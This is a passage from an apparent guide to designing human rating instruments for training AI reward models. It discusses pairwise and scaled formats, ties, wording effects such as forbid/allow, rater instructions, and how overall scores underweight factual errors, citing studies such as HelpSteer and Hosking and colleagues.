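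Asking how strong a preference is brings back scale drift, because one rater may choose "better" where another would choose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same six options for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters. One vendor handled the general, science and coding questions, and its ratings clustered around "better" in both directions. Another handled questions in languages other than English, and its ratings clustered near the middle. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual questions were easier, so the responses were closer in quality.

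Neither explanation is enough by itself. The first vendor also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where answers clustered in the middle. Raters expressed firm preferences on the coding questions, even though these came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, a developer who pools data from two vendors shouldn't assume that "much better" means the same thing in both datasets.

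### Ranking and best-worst choice

In a ranking, the rater puts several outputs in order. Ranking five outputs gives ten pairs, though the rater reads only five texts, and a reward model can learn from the pairs as usual. The pairs aren't independent, because a rater who misreads one output may get all four of its pairs wrong. Rankings also don't show how large the gaps between outputs are, and the order in the middle is often close to arbitrary.

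*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ranking with scoring for machine-written summaries. Ranking was more reliable for coherence but not for repetition, probably because many summaries had similarly little repetition and raters who weren't allowed ties had to invent an order. The experiment also suggests that scores too noisy to judge a single output may still work well for comparing systems once they are averaged. Raters who scored individual summaries agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition. But when the researchers split the data in half, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition.

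In best-worst choice, the rater sees a small set of outputs, often four, and picks only the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. The remaining pair, B and C, is probably the one the rater would find hardest to compare.

A developer can train a reward model on those five pairs, or calculate a simple score by subtracting the number of times an output was worst from the number of times it was best, then dividing by the number of times it appeared. For this score to work, the output has to appear in several different sets, because a mediocre answer looks good among bad ones. Like all comparisons, best-worst choice doesn't show whether an output is good enough to use, since the best of four may still be unusable. It suits short outputs such as headlines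 better than long answers, because the rater has to keep all four in mind.

### When the mean and the majority disagree

Scores and comparisons can pick different winners even if every rater is consistent. In the tax example from the first section, answer A sounds certain but gives the wrong deadline, while answer B is cautious and gives the right one. Suppose five raters score both answers from 1 to 5, and only raters 4 and 5 look up the deadline.

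| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Result | Mean 3.4 | Mean 3.8 | A, by three votes to two |

A wins the vote because each rater counts once, but B has the higher mean because its two large leads outweigh A's three small ones. The medians are tied at 4.

Here the mean gives the better result, but only because the two raters with strong opinions were right. If they had just hated A's tone, they would still have overruled the majority. The mean also depends on the spacing of the scale. If raters think of "excellent" as far above "good", so that a 5 is worth 7, A's mean rises to 4.2 and A wins, while the vote stays the same.

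Whether asking for strength combines the advantages of both formats depends largely on how the developer processes the answers. Suppose that three raters who never checked the date say A is slightly better, while two who did check it say B is better or much better. For both HelpSteer datasets, Nvidia kept the three answers closest to each other and averaged them. Here, that procedure would drop the answers from the two raters who checked the date and record that A is slightly better.

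In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three closest answers for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart. (The statistic is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more.) Some of that increase is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement. It is useful for filtering out careless raters, but it also discards good answers when raters in the minority know something the others don't.

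### Scores against comparisons in an experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested how often the two formats disagree. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen online raters scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, choosing one answer or marking the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They then converted the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4 and equal scores counted as a tie.

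The formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs, but ties account for most of that.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| Scores tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, scores had a winner | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats produced different winners in about one pair in seven. When both produced a winner, the winners matched about two-thirds of the time.

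Different people used each format, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth rater's comparisons with the combined verdict of the other three, and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives about 63%. Two combined verdicts should agree more often than a single rater and a combined verdict, so the format probably made a difference, but the headline figure of 60% makes that difference look much larger than it was.

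The results from GPT-3.5 are cleaner evidence because the same judge used both formats. Its scores and comparisons differed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties. Many of these ties arose because the researchers recorded a tie if the model's choice changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

It is harder to establish what raters paid attention to. The paper's abstract reports that people gave higher scores to denser answers but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. One of the paper's detailed examples suggests the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Raters who scored the answers gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke so many rules. Raters who compared the answers chose the second by two to one, and one of them called the first boring.

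The written explanations suggest, more modestly, that people who scored an answer tended to check it against the instructions, while people who compared two answers looked for whatever set them apart. Seeing the alternative may matter more than the scale. When people scored both answers side by side, the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate scores for 58% of pairs. Scores and comparisons also contradicted each other more often when the answers were closer in score. The average gap was 1.28 points when the two formats picked opposite winners and 1.58 when they picked the same one.

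### How the format changed which model won

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca to each of 553 new instructions. Human raters judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When human raters made comparisons, the answers selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, those selected by the score-trained model 39.2%, and randomly chosen Alpaca answers 33.9%. When they gave scores, the score-trained model improved on random answers by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. That 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much with 553 instructions, so the comparison-trained model's lead of about 6 points appeared only when the raters made comparisons.

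The result fully reversed when the researchers used a different kind of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The score-trained model won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave scores, and the comparison-trained model won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 made comparisons. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the scores to pairs and trained both reward models by the same method, so the labels seem to be responsible. A developer who trains and tests with the same format should therefore expect somewhat inflated results.

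### What later work found

This was a 2023 experiment with short answers from a weak model, and HelpSteer2-Preference found closer agreement between scores and preferences. Its raters saw both answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and then stated a preference. The preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Only 7.4% of the pairs had different scores but no overall preference.

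The two results are compatible. Nvidia's raters had just scored both answers when they compared them, so they could easily stay consistent, and the researchers had removed the judgments that disagreed most. The correlation shows that the formats can agree under these favourable conditions, but when different people score the answers separately, their scores may not match the preferences of people who compare them.

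For training, the choice of format made little difference. A regression model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.7% for the scaled Bradley-Terry model. Starting from the regression model and then training on comparisons with strength reached 93.7%, so each format apparently added something the other lacked. Nvidia's own researchers abandoned this test within months. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted that the top models all scored above 95% by then, and that some answers could be guessed from superficial clues.

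Converting scores to pairs afterwards is less attractive. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found in early experiments that such pairs trained comparatively poor Bradley-Terry models. Ties are an obvious problem, because a reward model that requires a winner can't use them. In the data from GPT-3.5, 57.4% of the pairs had equal scores.

### Ties, "both bad" and "cannot judge"

Nvidia gave its raters no tie option so that they would look for small differences instead of staying neutral. But 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs still averaged out to about zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. Nvidia left these pairs out of training. It could identify them because several raters had judged each pair, whereas with a single rater each near-tie would have looked like a real preference.

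Bansal and colleagues did offer a tie, with the label "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", and 30.9% of the combined comparisons were ties. The label mixes two situations that a developer would handle very differently. A rater who lacks the knowledge to choose would probably click it too. It's better to offer three separate options:

- "No meaningful difference" can count as half a win for each model. The simplest reward models have to skip it.
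- "Neither is acceptable" should count as a failure for both, and the prompt should go to whoever looks for faults.
- "I can't judge this" should send the pair to another rater, and should never count as a tie.

Nvidia's instrument had a version of the second option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. Nvidia removed a pair from HelpSteer3-Preference if even one rater chose this option. This keeps meaningless wins out of the training data, but it also means the reward model can't learn to recognise bad answers from the rejected pairs. A developer should keep a separate record of these prompts, because they are the ones on which every candidate failed.

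### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

A rater can understand an output and still think two answers to the item are reasonable. For example, whether a joke about late filers is rude may depend on who reads it. A forced choice makes the rater pick one answer, so the other is not recorded. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

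Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to whether a joke is rude, and 40 say yes. This could mean that 40 people think it's plainly rude and 60 think it plainly isn't. It could also mean that 20 think it's plainly rude, 40 think it plainly isn't, and 40 find both answers reasonable and split evenly. If people could mark both answers, 40 would accept "yes" in the first case and 60 in the second. A developer who removes jokes when at least half of people accept "yes" would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second.

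For a yes-or-no item, a "maybe" option solves the problem if the instructions define it as "both answers are reasonable". A tie option can do the same for comparisons. In simulations from an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), one rating per output with such an option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three forced-choice ratings. One extra option isn't enough for longer scales, because a five-point item has 31 possible combinations of reasonable answers.

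The problem matters most when a developer uses human ratings to choose an AI judge, because people and models may resolve doubtful cases differently. If people tend to choose "no" when in doubt and a model tends to choose "yes", their answers can differ even when their underlying judgments match. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller ratings.

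The earlier version includes an example with online comments, using data that had merged "not toxic" with "hard to say". Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the forced answers. It was also the best judge for deciding which comments to block if at most 20% of the people recorded under the merged answer would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% would have, Sonnet matched the human decision on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched it on 84%. The researchers had to assume the 20% and 30% figures because nobody had asked the raters whether they would also accept "toxic".

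Marking every reasonable answer takes more effort than choosing one. These experiments tested ways of selecting judges, so they don't show that marking every reasonable answer improves reward models. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest the easier compromise of collecting both kinds of answer for a small sample and using it to estimate what the forced choices left out.

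### Matching the format to the purpose

No format suits every use, and combining two is often worthwhile. For the tax assistant, asking raters which answer they prefer and how strongly, plus a yes-or-no question about whether each answer is safe to act on, would cover most needs.

| Purpose | Suitable format | What to add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model to rank answers | Pairwise choice with strength | "Neither is acceptable"; several raters per pair | Rewards have no fixed meaning |
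| Reject answers below a standard | Numbered scale with a label on each point | The same raters for all candidates | Scale drift and crowding near the top |
| Check one clear requirement | Yes or no | "Maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable | No degrees of quality |
| Compare two finished models | Pairwise choice in random order | Ties, and a separate count of serious failures | A high win rate can hide rare disasters |
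| Compare models on open-ended writing | Percentage chance that one system is better | Several outputs from each system | No data about single outputs |
| Grade outputs that have a known best version | Slider from 0 to 100 | Examples of the best and worst outputs | Numbers look more exact than they are |
| Order a few candidates fully | Ranking | Permission to tie | Arbitrary order in the middle |
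| Sort many short outputs | Best-worst choice | Several different sets for each output | The best may still be bad |
| Choose an AI judge for a debatable quality | All reasonable answers | A forced choice on a sample, for comparison | More work for raters |

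## Wording the question and the instructions

Suppose the designer of the tax assistant's instrument has chosen a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and writes this item: "Do you agree that this clear answer is not inaccurate or unhelpful?" A 4 could mean many different things, even though every word is familiar. The item breaks six common rules of survey writing, and fixing the faults one at a time shows the reason for each rule.

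### Repairing a poor item

Calling the answer "clear" praises it before the rater has judged it, and "Do you agree" mentions only one of the two possible views. *Ten simple rules for measuring the impact of workshops* (2018) describes leading questions as guiding people towards a desired response. Paid raters may be especially likely to give that response, because they may expect the client who wrote the item to check their work. Leading questions can look ordinary. The polling company YouGov gave some respondents a deliberately unbalanced version of a question about Ukraine, which asked whether they agreed that the government wasn't doing enough to help, without mentioning disagreement.

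"Not inaccurate" is a double negative. *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017) warns that double negatives take longer to understand and lead to more wrong answers. In a rating item, misreading a negative reverses the answer. A rater who has spotted a wrong deadline in the output needs to click "disagree", but will click "agree" if they lose track of the negatives.

Without the negatives, the item asks whether the answer is "accurate and helpful", which is two questions. People often answer only one part of a compound question, according to *Ten simple rules for measuring the impact of workshops*. Someone who finds the answer useful but wrong might choose 3, and so might someone who finds it mediocre in both respects. The designer should move accuracy to its own item, such as "Is every date and amount in this answer correct?"

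The remaining question, whether the answer is "helpful", doesn't specify who it should help. An accountant may learn nothing from a tax explanation that is exactly what a nervous first-time filer needs. "Would this help you?" and "Would this help the person who asked?" are both reasonable questions, but they measure different things, and raters who aren't told which one to answer will interpret "helpful" differently.

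The item also needs a time frame. In the earlier example, the user gave a thumbs-up to bad advice about a deduction and got a letter from the tax office a year later. A rater can't foresee that letter, but can judge whether the user could take her next step today.

Agree-disagree options make raters translate their opinion. Someone who thinks an answer is fairly helpful has to work out how strongly to agree that it is helpful. Disagreement can also be ambiguous, since a rater who disagrees that an answer "is the right length" may think it's too long or too short. Agree-disagree options also suit satisficing raters, who can agree with everything without reading much of it. Item-specific options describe the quality itself, such as "fairly helpful", so raters don't have to translate.

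| Change | The item after the change |
|---|---|
| None | Do you agree that this clear answer is not inaccurate or unhelpful? |
| Remove the leading words | Do you agree or disagree that this answer is not inaccurate or unhelpful? |
| Remove the negatives | Do you agree or disagree that this answer is accurate and helpful? |
| Keep to one matter | Do you agree or disagree that this answer is helpful? |
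| State the viewpoint | Do you agree or disagree that this answer would help the person who asked? |
| State the time frame | Do you agree or disagree that this answer would help the person who asked take the next step in her claim today? |
| Use item-specific options | Using only this answer, how far could the person who asked get today with the next step in her claim? |

The options for the final version could be "She couldn't start", "She could start but would get stuck", "She could finish with some guesswork" and "She could finish", plus "I can't judge this". The item is longer than the original, but raters have less to work out.

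A designer who isn't sure what the options should be can first ask a few raters an open question and base the options on their answers. Effortmark, reviewing a classic book of wording experiments, recommends starting with open questions and testing a lot. A language model can also look for faults in a draft. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 listed up to five features of each of 262 survey questions that might lead people to interpret it differently. The researchers then sorted these features into known faults, including double-barrelled and leading questions. Models have improved a lot since then, but the problems a model finds are still only guesses about how human raters will read an item.

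### Forbid and allow

Two wordings can follow all these rules, seem to mean the same thing, and still get different answers. The best-known example is an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* gives one of his questions as "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other version replaced "allow" with "forbid", so "no" to the first is logically the same as "yes" to the second. But 75% of respondents would not allow the speeches, and only 54% would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser experimented with the same two words in the 1970s, as CBS News recounts, and later studies confirmed the difference.

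Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. A later theory was that people with moderate opinions find "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme, so they answer "no" to both questions. *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman, 2006) reported ten experiments on what people take the answers to mean, and found that this theory was only part of the explanation. The answers to "allow" questions also have vaguer meanings than the answers to "forbid" questions. On this account, the wording changes how people convert their attitudes into a yes or a no, but not the attitudes themselves.

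This matters for policy items such as "Should the assistant be allowed to give this answer?" With percentages like Rugg's, a developer who blocks any answer that two-thirds of raters reject would block the answer under the "allow" wording and keep it under the "forbid" wording. A more balanced item would offer both actions, as in "Should the assistant give this answer or decline to?" The developer should also keep the wording fixed between rounds, because a change of verb could look like a change in public opinion.

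Wording can also affect comparisons. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reviews experiments in which people choosing an option paid more attention to its strengths, while people rejecting one paid more attention to its flaws. So a tax answer with an excellent explanation and a wrong deadline could win when raters choose which answer to keep, but lose when they choose which to reject.

The wording of the text that raters judge can also affect their ratings. In a survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people rate the harm in two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing but used different words. Ratings within a pair differed by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. This is a rough estimate because it rests on only two pairs. The researchers also ignored the direction of each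 difference, so random noise alone would have produced a figure above zero.

### Rewording in early chatbot studies

Chatbot researchers in the 2010s noticed that rewording a question could change how well raters agreed. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) describes two trials with 18 raters, who judged 40 replies to Twitter conversations. In one, raters scored how specific each reply was to its context, and agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.12). The researchers suspected that the terms and their own descriptions of them were hard to understand. In the other, they asked "How common is the response?" and kappa rose to 0.31.

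The new wording alone can't explain the better agreement between raters, because Lowe and colleagues also clarified the description and gave more intuitive examples. They also changed what the question measured. For example, a reply about submarines in a conversation about dinner is uncommon, but it isn't specific to the conversation. Raters may agree better because the new question is clearer, or because it asks about something different that is easier to judge. The researchers eventually dropped the item and asked only about overall quality.

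Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, chose their question wordings by measuring how often raters agreed. Raters read two conversations side by side and picked the better speaker. The researchers tested 13 questions on four qualities, with about 20 ratings per question, and measured the share of raters who chose the more popular answer.

| Quality | Wording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
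| Engaging | Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Interesting | Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| Interesting | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Human | Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| Human | Which speaker sounds more like a real person? | 76.9% |
| Knowledgeable | Which speaker is more knowledgeable? | 88.9% |
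| Knowledgeable | Which speaker is more well-informed? | 85.0% |

Raters agreed most often about which speaker was more interesting (86.7%) when the question had them suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring. The same kind of wording also worked best for knowledge, where all the raters agreed. But for humanness, where raters had to guess which speaker was human and which was a bot, it produced the lowest agreement of the three wordings, at 71.4%.

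These differences are less certain than they look. With 20 ratings, a percentage in this range typically varies by about 9 points by chance, so even the gap between 86.7% and 69.6% could be luck. Picking the highest-scoring wording from several noisy results also tends to exaggerate how good that wording is. All the ratings for a given question came from a single pair of conversations, which the researchers chose so that a human would clearly beat a weak, repetitive chatbot. A wording that works on such an easy pair may not help raters choose between two good models.

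Li and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understand a question as intended. In their test, raters could have noticed the chatbot repeating itself and voted against it whatever the question was. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) still reused the chosen wordings because earlier work had selected them for agreement. The question about a long conversation is a good one by the rules above, since it states whose preference counts and over what period.

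### Two ways to judge a path

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording can make raters' choices fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. The raters compared short clips from a grid world, a simple computer game in which a vehicle moves one square at a time, and did not judge any text.

The vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. It loses 1 point on an ordinary road square, but a coin there cancels the loss. Most clips showed three moves.

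There are two sensible ways to say which clip is better. The partial return of a clip is the number of points that the vehicle collects during it. Its regret is the number of points that the moves cost compared with the best possible play:

regret = best possible total from the start − (points in the clip + best possible total from where the clip ends)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. The best route crosses four road squares and then reaches the goal, for a total of −4 + 50 = 46. In the "direct" clip, the vehicle makes the first three of these moves. It has −3 points so far and can still earn 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. In the "wandering" clip, it moves away onto a coin, back to the start and onto the coin again. Its score so far is higher, at −1, but it is now six moves from the goal and can earn at most 45 more. Its regret is 46 − (−1 + 45) = 2.

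The wandering clip is therefore better by 2 points on partial return, while the direct clip is better by 2 points on regret. The algorithms convert such gaps into the probability that a rater prefers each clip, as Bradley-Terry does, so one that assumes partial return will learn incorrectly from raters who prefer the direct clip because it shows better driving.

Most algorithms assume partial return, so the researchers tried to change how raters expressed their preferences instead of changing the algorithm. They taught all raters the point values beforehand, so that raters were supposed to value the same things even though they judged the clips differently.

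### Changing only the question

In the purest test of wording, everyone had the same training and compared the same kinds of clips, but each group saw a different question:

- The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"
- The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- The regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Each group had nine people, and each person judged 50 pairs. The partial-return question worked to some extent. Raters chose the clip with the higher partial return 65.2% of the time, against 54.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The regret question made almost no difference. Choices matched regret 68.7% of the time, against 69.9% in the control group, though a second measure of fit improved very slightly. Raters who just said which path they preferred were already judging mostly by the quality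 of the decisions, so the regret question had less room to change their choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test with ten people per group. They added tunnels to the game that send the vehicle to another tunnel at random, so a good decision can turn out badly. Regret still measures the decision, but a third measure, the change in expected return, also counts where the vehicle happened to end up. To encourage raters to use this third measure, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

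Neither new question shifted choices significantly towards its target, but the "start with" question did shift them significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. Perhaps raters took "start with" to mean choosing a plan, though the researchers didn't ask them how they read it. Designers can't assume that a question's wording will have the effect they intend.

The researchers chose the questions by voting among themselves, without testing the alternatives on raters. One rejected candidate was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This may well have been a better way to ask about partial return, because it states the time frame, which raters have to infer from "immediate outcomes."

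They also checked whether the new questions led to better learned rewards. They trained reward functions on the choices, used each one to guide play in the game, and counted how often the play was nearly optimal. In the game without tunnels, both new questions did better than the control question. With tunnels, the "start with" question did better, but the decision-making question helped only with larger amounts of data. The researchers judged these results by comparing curves and didn't test them for significance.

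The results are probably also weaker than they look, because the significance tests treated several hundred choices as separate observations when they came from only nine or ten people per group. In the game without tunnels, the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, mostly for not understanding the game well enough or not paying attention, and replaced them until every group had nine. The results therefore apply to raters who passed a fairly strict filter.

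The experiment is good evidence that a few words can change choices when raters know the same facts and scoring rules, but it doesn't provide wording that can be reused for text. In most language model training, a rater judges a single reply, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears in that setting. They expect the approach to be more useful for models that work through many steps. For example, an AI tax agent that stops to ask for a missing receipt has made less progress than one that guesses the amount, but it has made the better decision. A rater comparing the two needs to know whether to judge the progress or the decision.

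### Teaching raters a rule

The same researchers tested two stronger methods. In one, they showed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, which is impossible in practice because a developer who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need raters. In the other, they taught people to calculate the measure, walked them through an example, gave them practice with feedback, and told them how not to choose. They also changed the question, for example by asking which path had the highest "score so far".

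The table shows how often raters chose the clip that the target measure favoured.

| What the researchers changed | Target | Control group | Target group | Significant shift? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Displayed the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
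| Taught the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
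| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

The groups had 39 to 43 people when the researchers displayed the numbers, and ten when they taught the rule. Teaching partial return raised the match by about 22 points, roughly twice as much as changing the question alone. But it also made the learned rewards worse, probably because the data included too few pairs in which one clip reached the destination early. An algorithm that assumes partial return needs such pairs, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the results. Raters can follow the instructions perfectly and still produce poor training data if they see the wrong comparisons.

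Raters also followed rules they only partly agreed with. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught to judge by partial return gave that rule an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for regret. Some of their choices therefore reflected the designer's standard rather than their own.

When people learned the rule in the delivery game and then rated clips from a space game with different point values, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret takes more work to calculate and these raters also had to learn a second game. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 versus 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in calculating the measure (4.6 versus 6.0).

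The confidence figures support this explanation better than the concentration figures do, since 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. The control group also matched regret 72.9% of the time without training, so there was less room to improve. The researchers suggest teaching regret as an intuition instead of a calculation, but they haven't tested this.

### Examples in the instructions

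Examples are often the quickest way to explain a rule, but people may copy features of an example that are irrelevant to the rule. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that paid workers had written for testing language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a simple pattern of words, and so did about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name in almost the same words, and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

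The pattern could have been the natural way to ask such questions, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment with ten graduate students. In a task about the duration of events, 68% of the students' questions used the "how long" pattern when the instructions included examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. In a task about working out who or what a word refers to, the share that used "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without.

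These workers were writing questions, not rating outputs, so the evidence for raters is indirect, but raters could make a similar mistake. If every bad answer in the tax assistant's instructions is long and every good one is short, raters may learn to mark down long answers. The designer can prevent this by including short and long examples of both correct and wrong answers, with a sentence explaining each verdict.

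Adding more examples of the same kind may not help. In five of the datasets, the pattern was even more common in workers' writing than in the instructions, and these datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied examples and suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool. That makes sense when workers write new material, but raters who see different examples may apply different standards, so it's safer to show all raters the same varied set.

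### How much to write

Longer instructions are worth having when raters need a rule they wouldn't arrive at themselves. The people in the game experiments rarely judged by partial return until someone taught them to. A rule about when truthfulness outranks helpfulness also needs explaining, because thoughtful people can disagree about it. But if raters already judge the way the designer wants, a long explanation mainly takes up their time. As a rough guide, people in the game experiments who learned no rule finished in about half the time.

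Length is a particular problem when raters have to keep all of it in mind. *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* gives the example of a survey that told people to read several attached papers before answering. A better arrangement is to put the definition and the priority rule next to the item, give raters a few practice cases with feedback, and keep rare exceptions in a document that they can search. (How to arrange the items on the page is a separate decision.)

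Few current guidelines are public, which D'Alonzo and colleagues criticise. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT are still useful, partly because they are public and were written for people.

The prompt for an AI judge in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* is newer. Besides the conditions on empathy and brevity mentioned earlier, it compares the ideal assistant to a friend or an expert in the subject. One question it suggests to the judge is whether the response was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help.

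This is good material for a guideline for human raters, but it needs editing. The suggested question covers three qualities at once and is about the attempt rather than the result, so a sincere answer with the wrong tax deadline could pass. The final instruction is to choose the "most helpful and honest response", but there is no rule for when one response is more helpful and the other more honest. A designer who adapts this material should split that choice into two questions or state which quality comes first.

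## Deciding how many questions to ask and in what order

A designer who splits "most helpful and honest" into two questions could also add questions about clarity, tone, length and safety. Or she could ask one overall question, such as "How good is this answer?" An overall question is quick to answer, and raters can factor in faults the designer didn't think of. But if a rater gives the tax answer a 3, the designer can't tell whether the rater missed the wrong deadline or noticed and forgave it.

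Specific questions make raters look for particular faults, but they take longer to answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) wanted to know what overall scores miss. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, they paid raters £0.30 to give two outputs overall scores and £0.60 to check the outputs for errors.

### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 outputs for three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Most came from four language models, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of raters scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same outputs for ten types of error, answering yes or no for each.

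The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. For each error, the table gives the expected drop in the overall score when an output has that error.

| Error | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|
| Refuses a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Ignores format or length requirements | 0.76 |
| Includes irrelevant material | 0.60 |
| Repeats itself | 0.53 |
| Gets a fact wrong | 0.35 |
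| Misrepresents information from the request | 0.21 |
| Causes harm or offence, has poor grammar, exceeds a chatbot's scope, or contradicts itself | 0 |

Harmful errors occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so the regression had very few examples from which to estimate their effect. The zeros therefore don't mean that raters would tolerate harmful answers.

The low figure for factual errors is harder to interpret. Raters may not have noticed the errors, or may not have minded them. The group checking for errors also agreed less about facts than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a chance-corrected measure), and noisy error labels tend to make a regression underestimate an error's importance. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains on overall scores like these would penalise a wrong tax deadline less than a missing bullet point.

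### Why asking directly isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to ask raters about facts directly. Hosking and colleagues tested how well this works by giving models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative, like an expert on the subject, or cautious and uncertain. Raters then checked the outputs for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

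| Tone of the output | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, but raters found less than a third as many. The same thing happened with misrepresented information, which raters found in 2.6% of assertive outputs and the researchers found in 19.3%.

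The researchers' percentages are rough. They divided their 300 outputs among five styles, so each percentage is based on at most 60 outputs, and they acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. But even in outputs written without any instruction about tone, the researchers found almost five times as many factual errors as the raters did, a gap too large for sampling to explain.

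Splitting the question therefore helps with coverage, because raters have to give an answer about every fault on the list. It doesn't remove bias. A rater who would have given a confident answer a high overall score may also click "yes" under "Is every date and amount in this answer correct?", because the answer sounds as if someone has already checked. (Whether raters with more knowledge of the subject do better is a separate question.)

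### The halo effect

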